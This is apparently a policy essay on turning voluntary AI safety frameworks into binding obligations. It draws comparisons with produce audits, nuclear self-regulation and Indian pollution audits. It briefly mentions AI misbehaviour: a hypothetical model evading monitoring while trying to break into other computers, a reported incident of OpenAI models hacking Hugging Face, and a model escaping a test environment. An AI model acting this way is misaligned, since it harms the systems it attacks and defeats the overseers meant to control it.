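The companies had no deadlines until December, when they met the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The White House published the resulting deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model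 safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Each company will hire its own auditor, and will presumably choose and pay it. The December commitments don't specify who pays, require anyone else to approve the choice, or define what makes an auditor independent. Mascellino's account of the accord includes no such terms either. In many produce audits, the grower also chooses and pays the auditor, though a supermarket may limit the choice to approved firms.

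The companies' minimum standards also aren't due until a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor who starts work in early January might have only a company's own safety policy to measure it against. The standards due in January are internal, and the published commitments don't require all six companies to adopt the same ones, so one company could pass an audit with controls that would fail at another. The signatories may eventually share a standard, since they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

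The auditor's findings go to the board committee. None of the December commitments requires a company to show those findings to the government, its customers or the public. The release summaries that SB 53 requires may include some information about them. A hospital choosing between two AI systems might know that both developers had been audited without knowing what either auditor found.

The auditors also seem to have no power to stop a release. If an auditor discovered, a week before a launch, that a company's monitoring system missed most attempts by the new model to break into other computers, the auditor would report this to the board committee, which the accord makes responsible for ensuring that the company fixes the problem. The December commitments don't require the company to postpone the launch until then. Directors could insist on a delay, but the auditor could only advise one,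 while hoping for another contract from the same company.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Two of the signatories had already given outsiders access on more specific terms. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members from the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees'. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

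In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators should be able to learn far more than a visiting auditor like the one at Jensen Farms, who had only about four hours. Someone who works inside an AI company for months can read internal messages, if their access extends that far, and can notice when the company quietly drops a scheduled safety test.

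Much depends on how the companies use their remaining control over publication. A company could reasonably remove a description of an unfixed security flaw, since attackers would find it useful. It would be worrying if a company removed an evaluator's reason for thinking a model was unsafe. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, because a report published a month late can't help customers decide whether to use the model at launch. OpenAI can only request a delay, so an evaluator could refuse, at some risk to its future access.

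Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff may see as much of the company as an examiner sees of a bank, but they are there at Anthropic's invitation, while an examiner works for the government and has legal powers that the bank can't take away.

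## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in contracts, insurance and state law

The six companies that signed the White House accord still have to write minimum standards for their own controls. A company that wanted to borrow from existing federal advice would probably start with the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The framework is the closest counterpart in AI to the 1998 produce guide, because it is also voluntary federal advice in general terms. But the FDA could act against contaminated food, whereas NIST isn't a regulator, so NIST itself can't penalize a company that ignores its advice.

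Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency held three workshops and took comments on two drafts before finishing it. The framework is for organizations of any size, in any industry, that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

### Four functions and no passing grade

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a company that runs apartment buildings wants an AI system to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. Under "govern", it puts someone in charge of the system's risks, trains the staff and decides how much risk it will accept. Under "map", it works out how the system could hurt people. A tenant with little English might describe a gas leak, and the system might rank the message below one about a dripping tap.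 Managers should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead.

Under "measure", the company tests the system before using it and regularly afterward, perhaps on old messages whose urgency it already knows. Under "manage", it acts on the results, which might mean improving the system, having a person read every message that mentions a smell, or abandoning the idea.

A company can't pass or fail the framework. NIST writes that the recommended actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets organizations choose among them. One item calls for showing that a system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", but each company sets its own tolerance. If tests show that a system misses one urgent message in 50, a landlord who accepts one in 20 has met that part of the item, while a landlord with the same system who accepts only one in 1,000 has not, although their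 tenants face the same danger. The FDA's definition of "adequate" irrigation water was circular in much the same way.

NIST had good reasons for leaving the number out. An error rate that hardly matters in recommending films would be dangerous in detecting gas leaks. NIST also found no consensus on how to measure AI risks reliably, and warned that people can game the measurements and that laboratory results may not match results in real use. It conceded that where nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable.

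### What Texas offers companies that follow NIST

Several state legislatures have attached legal consequences to this advice. Texas gives companies a narrower defense than the one described in *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of these laws for the Future of Privacy Forum. The survey describes a defense for companies that comply with the NIST framework or a similar one.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of four ways. One is "an internal review process", which counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's supplement on generative AI "or another nationally or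 internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems".

If a team at a rental company builds a screening tool meant to turn away applicants of one race, and the head office discovers this in an internal review, the state can't hold the company liable as long as it substantially follows the NIST supplement. A company that followed the supplement but never noticed the tool would get no protection from this clause. A company that found the tool by testing it would have a defense without following any framework, because testing is one of the three other routes to the defense.

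Texas companies have other protections that don't depend on NIST. The law presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise, and the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Only the attorney general can sue, though licensing agencies can impose some follow-up penalties. The penalty for a violation that a company can't fix is between $80,000 and $200,000. The clause therefore gives companies only a modest reason to adopt the framework.

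As Fryc describes them, bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further by protecting companies from product liability suits, which injured people bring themselves. To qualify, developers would have to test and audit their systems in line with industry best practices and send the attorney general a data sheet covering known risks. Companies that use AI but don't develop it would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. A tenant hurt after an AI system misread a message might then lose a claim because the landlord had adopted a framework that requires no particular level of safety.

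### Laws that can change under a company

Colorado had gone furthest in writing NIST's advice into law. Its original AI Act required companies that used certain AI systems to have a risk management program aligned with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or a comparable framework. It also gave companies that complied a defense against the state attorney general. But a working group dropped the references to outside standards from its proposed revision, and Colorado repealed and replaced the act on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

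The replacement takes effect in January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to tell customers when AI influences a decision about them, show them the data behind a refusal, and let them correct mistakes. It is much easier for a customer to tell whether a bank has done these things than whether it has managed risk well.

The federal advice is changing too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST had not finished the revision by the summer of 2026, according to a notice above the online text of its *Executive Summary* (2023). The changes could be substantial, since the 2023 version has a category on workforce diversity and an item on environmental impact. NIST has also been adding to the framework, and in April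 2026 it released a concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The Texas defense depends on the "most recent version" of NIST's supplement on generative AI, so federal officials could change what a Texas company must do to qualify if they revised the supplement, and the Texas legislature would not have to vote on the change.

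### Customers, bank examiners and insurers

A business customer can make the framework binding with one sentence in a purchase contract, such as "the supplier shall maintain a risk management program consistent with the NIST framework". A supplier without such a program would then be in breach of contract, even though NIST describes the framework as voluntary. NIST also recommends having policies on the risks from other companies' software and data, which gives a company that follows the framework a reason to question its own suppliers.

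Governments also buy AI, and California has recently required vendors seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The framework, OCC (2026), covers subjects including testing, internal audits and the risks from outside vendors. A bank that expects an examiner to ask about its AI vendor will probably want written answers from the vendor first.

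Insurers could apply similar pressure, as some did with nanotechnology firms. An insurer might ask on its application form whether a company follows the NIST framework, and charge more or refuse coverage if the answer is no. A company that falsely answered yes could be worse off, because insurers can often refuse to pay if a customer misstated something important. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and they have few for new kinds of AI accident. Until they have more, they can't easily tell whether companies that follow NIST's advice have fewer accidents, so they might charge less to companies that have only done the paperwork.

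### A tenant sues the landlord

An injured person can also use the framework in court, even in a state with no AI law. Suppose the system sorting repair requests ranks a tenant's report of a gas smell as routine. Nobody comes, and an explosion the next day injures the tenant. In a negligence claim, the tenant would have to show that the landlord's lack of reasonable care caused the injury.

First, assume the landlord never tested the system. The tenant's lawyer could show the jury that a federal agency had recommended testing before deployment and regularly afterward, which would make it hard for the landlord to argue that nobody had thought of it. Fryc quotes a 2012 decision in a case against a cruise line, in which a federal court wrote that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible" on the standard of care. The landlord could still reply that the framework is voluntary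 and lets companies choose among its recommendations. It could also argue that a test would have missed this message, so its failure to test didn't cause the injury.

If the landlord had followed the framework closely, it might have tested the system, found that the system missed one urgent message in 50, recorded that this was within its own tolerance, and gone ahead. NIST would not have told it that this rate was acceptable. The records would help show that the landlord took the risk seriously, but they would also prove that it knew the system missed urgent messages. If a simple filter could have sent every message containing the word "gas" to a person, the jury might well decide that a reasonable landlord would have added one.

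American courts have long held that following industry custom isn't a complete defense, so the landlord couldn't rely only on the fact that other landlords do the same. Otherwise, companies could lower the standard of care by all neglecting the same precaution. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. They had no working radios to receive the weather reports that would have warned them, and most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

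To rely on custom, the tenant would also have to prove that testing is customary among landlords. That requires evidence of what landlords actually do, and NIST's framework is only evidence of what an agency recommended in 2023.

A company can owe punitive damages even if it followed its industry's standards. Fryc cites a carmaker that met industry standards but resisted safer designs to save money, and another company that knew of a remaining danger and didn't warn people. A landlord might also owe punitive damages if its files showed that it had rejected the gas filter over a small cost.

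The evidence in the survey doesn't yet support Fryc's conclusion that courts "are already using" frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care. The decisions it quotes on the standard of care date from 2000 and 2012, before the framework existed, and neither concerned AI. They make it likely that a judge would let a jury see the framework, but they don't show how much weight the jury would give it.

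### ISO 42001 and the return of the certificate

A supplier's promise to follow a document is of little use to a buyer if the document doesn't define what counts as compliance. Supermarkets had this problem with the FDA's guide and solved it with audits. In AI, the nearest equivalent is ISO 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and a partner body published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organization meets them.

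To be certified, the landlord would need a written AI policy, a method for assessing risks, people assigned to carry it out, internal audits and regular management reviews. An auditor would look for records of each. The certificate would apply to the landlord's management of AI and wouldn't establish that the system can recognize a gas leak, because the landlord still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. USDA's farm checklist has the same weakness on irrigation water. ISO 42001 belongs to the same family as ISO 9000, which two food safety consultants had criticized as recordkeeping.

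A certificate may still be worth having, because a landlord who has to write down how the system could fail is more likely to think of a missed report of a gas leak. But a buyer who sees only the certificate won't learn that the system misses one urgent message in 50. An injured tenant who sued a careless auditor would also face the question that divided judges after the Jensen Farms outbreak, whether an auditor owes a duty of care to people outside the contract.

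California has begun to regulate AI auditors. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the version that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, a state agency designates independent verification organizations based on their expertise. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

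Legislators had narrowed SB 813 two weeks earlier. They removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and made clear that no developer has to hire an auditor, according to BSA, a software trade group that welcomed both changes. California therefore has a way to approve auditors but has dropped its plan to write the safety standards they might have applied.

### The case for private standards

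In *Taking Standards Seriously*, legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards are the most promising way to govern AI, without claiming they are ideal. In their view, no real institution can be expert, fast, precise and democratically accountable at once, so private standards should be compared with government regulation as it actually works.

On that comparison, Mueller and Yoo think private standards have four advantages. Companies can try several and keep the best, the people who write them know the technology and can revise them quickly, and the standards apply across borders. They point to Wi-Fi, which beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range. Their example of government failure is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption standard of the 1990s that gave police access to private messages. Few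 people adopted it, and a researcher found serious security flaws in it.

They concede that private standards don't bind anyone, that industry may capture the process, and that the public may have little say. They believe better procedures and government support can keep these problems manageable.

The Wi-Fi example is weaker support for safety standards than it looks. Anyone with a laptop could tell which connection was faster, so competition rewarded the better technology. A buyer usually can't tell whether an AI system is safe, just as a shopper can't see whether lettuce is clean. If two certificates look equally good to customers, a supplier has an incentive to choose the cheaper and easier one, and Jensen Farms had that kind of choice among auditors.

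The people at risk may also not be the buyers. The landlord selects the AI system and the certificate, but the tenant bears the risk from the gas pipes. Mueller and Yoo's argument works better where the buyer bears most of the harm, as when a company's own records are at stake.

Their argument about the weakness of government rules is stronger. The FDA couldn't settle on lasting numerical limits for irrigation water, and an agency would struggle even more with a technology that changes every few months. But the choice is less stark than their comparison suggests, because a government can decide what companies must achieve and leave much of the engineering to others. As they note, the European Union has asked private standards bodies to write the detailed standards that support its AI Act.

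### How far this reaches the most capable models

So far, most of this pressure falls on companies that use AI, such as landlords and banks. Montana, for example, requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. The Texas law also covers developers, but its prohibitions mostly concern deliberate wrongdoing, so a developer whose model unexpectedly escaped a test environment would probably not have violated them.

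Legislators have avoided naming NIST or ISO 42001 in laws and bills about the most advanced models. Fryc found that these laws and bills refer instead to "industry-consensus best practices" or to national and international standards in general. A developer could comply with California's law by describing a fairly limited use of such practices and standards.

The framework also offers little guidance on when OpenAI or Anthropic should stop. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds, so a developer that follows it still decides for itself how much risk of catastrophe to tolerate. A developer that sets that level too high could endanger people in every country, whereas a landlord's mistake endangers its tenants. At least one leading developer has had an outside auditor check its management system, since Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO 42001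 certification. That audit doesn't establish whether a particular model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Customers may put pressure on these developers sooner than legislators do. A bank that must explain its vendor's risks to an examiner can ask Anthropic or OpenAI for test results, but a small bank has little power to insist. Illinois has gone further than customers with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to Fox-Sowell.

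NIST has also started writing advice that fits these models better. On November 24, 2026, it asked for public comments on a draft described in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" usually means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. If NIST finishes the document, an auditor in Illinois could use it to judge a developer's tests, even though NIST offers it only as best practice.

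## Whether the produce history predicts the path of AI frameworks

Legislators, customers and federal officials have begun to attach consequences to voluntary AI safety advice, much as supermarkets did to the FDA's 1998 guide. To predict that the rest of the produce history will repeat itself in AI is to argue from analogy, which means reasoning that two things alike in some ways will be alike in others. This works only if the shared features are the ones that caused the outcome. In produce, the likely causes were these:

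1. The government published safety advice that was too general for an inspector to check.
2. Supermarkets feared that shoppers would blame them for a farm's mistake.
3. Outbreaks that everybody heard about made that blame more expensive.
4. An outside audit let a supermarket show that it had taken care, and the farm usually paid for it.

Supermarkets then required their suppliers to follow the voluntary guidance, and auditors decided in practice what that meant. If the same four conditions hold in AI, voluntary safety frameworks are likely to become compulsory in a similar way.

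### How well the argument explains produce

Growers' own reports support much of this account. In *U.S. Produce Growers' Decisionmaking Under Evolving Food Safety Standards*, a USDA case study by Astill, Minor and colleagues (2019), growers said they had adopted safety practices largely because shops and restaurants demanded them. Minor and colleagues also cite a finding by Lichtenberg and Tselepidakis (2016) that farms selling more of their crop to shops and restaurants were more likely to test their water, soil additives or produce.

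There is less evidence about why retailers began requiring audits. The two retailers in the Cornell interviews that had required audits the longest didn't explain why they had started. According to *Food Safety Standards Requirement Setting and GAP Audit Program* (2025), no earlier study had directly explored how buyers set their requirements. Fear of blame plausibly motivated Safeway and Albertsons, but this is partly a guess.

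Disasters also seem to have done more to spread the audits than to start them. Safeway acted in 1999, but most of the interviewed retailers followed only after the outbreaks of 2008 and later. Even in 2015–16, only 39 percent of growers who sold mainly to fresh markets had third-party audits, according to a USDA Economic Research Service survey. More than half of growers who sold through several kinds of market had them, perhaps because each kind of buyer could make its own demands.

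The history therefore supports only the modest prediction that an AI safety requirement will start with the suppliers of a few powerful buyers and take years to reach others.

### The four conditions in AI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The paper acknowledges that a young field may naturally score badly against industries with decades of practice. More seriously, it found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterward whether it had kept its word. An auditor would find such a framework about as hard to apply as the FDA's advice on irrigation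 water.

It is less clear in AI than in produce who fears blame for someone else's mistake. Shoppers buy a farm's produce through a supermarket, but many people get an AI model directly from its developer. Banks and other businesses that build on another company's model are more like supermarkets, since their own customers will complain to them first.

The federal government might also expect blame after an AI disaster, but it has a competing fear that oversight could weaken the US lead over China. Safeway had no similar reason to go easy on lettuce growers. When Trump canceled the planned signing of his testing order in May 2026, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

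At the end of 2025 the AI industry had not yet had a major accident, as Trout (2025) noted in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Seven months later OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and by the end of September six companies had promised the White House that they would use outside auditors or evaluators. The attack was alarming enough to change company policy, but it injured nobody, whereas the spinach outbreak killed three people and emptied shelves across the country.

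Companies can already buy proof of care for ordinary business uses of AI. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint product from AICPA, an accountants' association, and AIUC, the AI insurance company where Trout works. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's data controls, with a certificate for AI agents that involves new technical tests every quarter.

Proof takes more work to produce for the most capable models. The six METR staff with employee-like access to Anthropic put in far more skilled work than an auditor who spent four hours at Jensen Farms. But a company could meet the White House accord with much less work than METR's. Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to conduct an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest.

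### Few developers and many customers

A few supermarket chains bought from thousands of farms, so a chain could usually replace a farm that refused its terms. In AI, there are few sellers instead. According to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. A small bank that wanted a stricter safety test from one of them would be unlikely to get it by threatening to leave.

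Purchase contracts will therefore probably constrain frontier developers less than they constrained farms, unless the buyer is the federal government. The closest AI counterpart to a small farm is a startup that builds a product on another company's model and sells it to hospitals or banks. Those customers can switch suppliers, so they can insist on a certificate. If buyers turn voluntary AI frameworks into requirements, as they did with produce guidance, they may well start with these startups, while the companies whose models pose the greatest danger negotiate with governments.

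### Developers who write their own rules

The FDA did not grow lettuce, so it had no commercial reason to make its advice easy to follow. AI developers, by contrast, write their own frameworks. The White House accord, whose terms Basu summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," leaves them to write their own minimum standards too.

Clark and Hadfield explain in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) why an industry might welcome the job of writing its own standards. Governments often build public rules on private ones, as the United States did when it based securities regulation on the stock exchanges' own rules. Companies that expect regulation therefore have a reason to write standards early, to influence the rules that follow. Clark and Hadfield, who were both affiliated with OpenAI at the time, also object that self-regulation lacks political accountability.

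AI developers draft their own frameworks, so the advice is likely to weaken at an earlier stage than it did in produce. The FDA wrote recommendations on washing melons, and a private auditing company later left them out of its scoring. An AI developer can leave a demanding test out of its framework before any audit takes place. An honest audit would then confirm only that the company had met the easier commitments it chose.

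Outside auditors could still make voluntary AI frameworks more effective. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four scenarios for governing AI models once they are in use, and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Three of the mechanisms it considers can't work in that scenario because they need a trusted third party to vouch for the results. The paper says an industry consortium with independent auditors or accredited laboratories might do better.

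### Harms that are hard to trace

Investigators traced the contaminated spinach of 2006 to four fields. Attempts to trace contaminated produce often fail, but a farm that sells it still runs a real risk of being identified.

Some of the harms that AI frameworks address would be harder to trace. If someone released a dangerous pathogen, investigators might never learn that an AI model had helped, or which one. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can search any conversation records it has kept, but it has no such records for a model that people download and run privately.

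If victims can't identify the responsible developer, they can't sue it, and insurers have no claims to base premiums on. The most feared harms may also never happen, so a poor audit could go undiscovered for decades. Jensen Farms' "superior" score was discredited within weeks because people fell ill. An AI developer's certificate might never be tested that way, so the quality of the audit would matter even more.

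### Faster technology and an earlier law

The FDA could leave its guide unrevised for a decade partly because lettuce changed little in that time. An AI audit can be out of date when the developer releases its next model. More frequent testing helps, but if the owners of a standard revise it every few months, they also have more chances to loosen it.

AI frameworks have gained legal force much faster than the produce guide did. The table gives the approximate time since the first voluntary document in each industry.

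| Step | Produce | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary document | October 1998: FDA and USDA guide | September 2023: Anthropic's first policy |
| Outside audits become a requirement | April 1999: Safeway (6 months) | July 2026: Illinois law (3 years) |
| Incident followed by tighter controls | September 2006: spinach outbreak (8 years) | July 2026: Hugging Face attack (3 years) |
| Industry agreement with outside checks | February 2007: California leafy greens agreement (8 years) | September 2026: White House accord (3 years) |
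| Major American statute | January 2011: Food Safety Modernization Act (12 years) | September 2025: California's SB 53 (2 years) |
| Legal duties bind the largest firms | January 2018 (19 years) | January 2026 (2 years) |

The starting dates are somewhat arbitrary, since both industries had made earlier promises. The table also compares a federal food law with a state AI law, though states acted early on produce too. Florida made good agricultural practices compulsory for its tomato growers in 2007.

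The two histories differ in order as well as speed. Produce buyers demanded audits first, and Congress acted after more than a decade of experience with those audits. California regulated AI developers before the Hugging Face attack and before outside audits were common. Its legislators had few established practices to copy, which helps explain why they mostly required developers to keep their own promises.

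### Four predictions and the evidence so far

The produce history suggests four things to look for as outside audits of AI developers become more common.

One prediction from the produce history is that auditors will grade AI developers against existing industry practice, as PrimusLabs graded farms. This is untested because no company has published an audit under the accord. Some early signs support it. California asks developers how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and the accord's auditors may have few standards to apply except the companies' own. The prediction would be wrong if an auditor marked a developer down for a weakness that all its competitors shared.

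Official advice will drop out of the scoring. This prediction is also untested, and the produce record is mixed, since PrimusLabs stopped using the FDA's guidance while USDA's auditors kept using it. NIST's draft advice on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things should eventually provide a test. If NIST finishes it, auditors will have to decide whether to lower a developer's score for ignoring it.

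AI legislation so far has not followed the produce pattern, in which small companies bear the heaviest costs for their size. California reserves its strictest duties for the largest developers, and only giant companies signed the accord. Private certificates could still shift the heavier burden to small companies. Desai warns that some assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers, who have less revenue to spread the cost over, just as small growers had fewer acres.

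Early evidence supports the prediction that private audits will continue after governments pass laws. All nine retailers in the Cornell interviews planned to keep their audits under the federal produce rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded outside evaluators' access after SB 53 took effect, although the law doesn't require them to hire any. But SB 53's requirements have applied for less than a year, and the law sets no safety standard that could have made a private audit unnecessary. The evidence would be stronger if a government tested models thoroughly itself and customers still wanted a private certificate.

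### Why nuclear operators took a different path

One industry is a very small sample. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some of these works raise a similar concern, that a single history can't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. Hatz nevertheless argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can warn people about approaches that failed. The produce history is probably more reliable as such a warning than as a forecast.

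Parts of the produce pattern have also appeared in the garment industry. After the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, Western retailers wrote workplace safety standards into their supply contracts and had factories inspected, much as powerful produce buyers had done after a disaster. Clark and Hadfield report that European retailers went further than American ones, accepting binding arbitration and union representatives on the governing board. The two groups therefore differed in who could hold them to their commitments.

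After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants, without waiting for their customers to require it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that INPO had no legal authority over them. Yet *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member. By the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

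Several pressures push the utilities to comply with INPO. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, which made them "hostages of each other", in a phrase Trout takes from a history of the industry. The utilities' mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. Government regulators can also revoke a plant's license. Trout recounts that INPO once got two top executives at a plant owner fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. A utility that dislikes its INPO inspection can't replace INPO with a more lenient inspector, whereas Jensen Farms could choose from a list of about ten auditors.

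Safety also saved the utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and research at MIT in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Camacho writes that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but the government regulated the plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed.

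In some ways AI resembles nuclear power more than farming. The federal commission that investigated the oil spill admired INPO, but World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* pointed out that only 26 utilities owned America's reactors, which made the model harder to copy in the oil industry. Even fewer companies develop frontier AI. Trout argues that these companies also share a reputation, because one careless developer could cause a public backlash against all of them.

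Spinach growers also suffered for each other's mistakes in 2006, when careful farms lost sales along with the rest. They responded with the leafy greens agreement, under which state employees inspect every member's suppliers. Individual supermarkets, concerned about their own reputations, had earlier accepted only certificates from auditors whom the farms often chose. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that companies may accept stricter inspection when they expect to share the blame for a competitor's mistake.

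Most of the other pressures on nuclear utilities don't apply to AI developers. No statute requires developers to hold a license, and when Trout wrote, AI insurance covered only small and medium-sized accidents. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO, and doubts that a specialized insurer for catastrophic AI risks will form unless governments intervene. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, but the gap in coverage is real. Developers also compete for the same customers, while most American utilities in 1979 had their own territories.

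A shared reputation can encourage secrecy as well as safety. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle.

INPO is now having trouble attracting newcomers. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier program. An adviser to another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, so membership may grow. But many of the newcomers have never built a reactor or had an accident with one. The established utilities were also slow to organize. Although a 1975 law made them share the cost of one another's major accidents, they founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident.

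## Conditions that separate a protective standard from a captured one

Supermarkets, nuclear operators and legislators have all made voluntary safety standards hard to ignore, but some of those standards seem to have protected the public much better than others. The differences suggest seven conditions for a protective standard:

1. Auditors don't depend on the firms they inspect for work or pay.
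2. A firm that breaks the standard faces a real penalty.
3. The public can read the standard.
4. Auditors score firms against the best available advice.
5. Someone revises the standard after an incident.
6. People harmed by a careless audit can sue the auditor.
7. Small firms can afford to comply.

The evidence is strongest for the first condition, because researchers tested it in a randomized experiment. The evidence for most of the others comes from individual cases.

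### Auditors who need the client's business

Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, explain why food auditors have an incentive to be lenient. A food company usually has to buy its own certificate and wants the cheapest one its customers will accept. Auditors compete for its business, so they gain by making the audit less demanding. Some inspect less thoroughly, perhaps finishing a packing house in one morning, while others understate the risk of what they find, perhaps recording a filthy drain as a minor fault.

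A conflict of interest can distort an audit without a bribe or even a conscious decision to cheat. The legal scholars Lytton and McAllister consider this conflict a structural feature of any system in which a firm pays for its own audit. They give credit ratings and environmental audits as other examples.

People in the business are aware of the problem. Mark Jarvis, who ran the auditing company Steritech, said in Food Safety News' *Q&A with Steritech's Food Safety CEO* that manufacturers will choose "cheap and easy over expensive and rigorous" if they can. Experts on factory labor audits told Human Rights Watch that they felt more pressure when suppliers appointed and paid the auditors than when brands did, according to The Outlaw Ocean Project's *Researchers point to flaws in audit industry*. Someone has to repeat the auditors' measurements to establish how much the conflict distorts the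 results, because interviews can't show that.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced outside audits of highly polluting factories in 1996. Each factory hires an auditing firm, which visits in three seasons each year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules look strict because a firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row and can lose its certification for a false report.

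The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the pollution audit reports were unreliable (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the required samples.

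The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks, and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

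The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors, and near the end of the experiment the researchers checked some of those plants too. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of the plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

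Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

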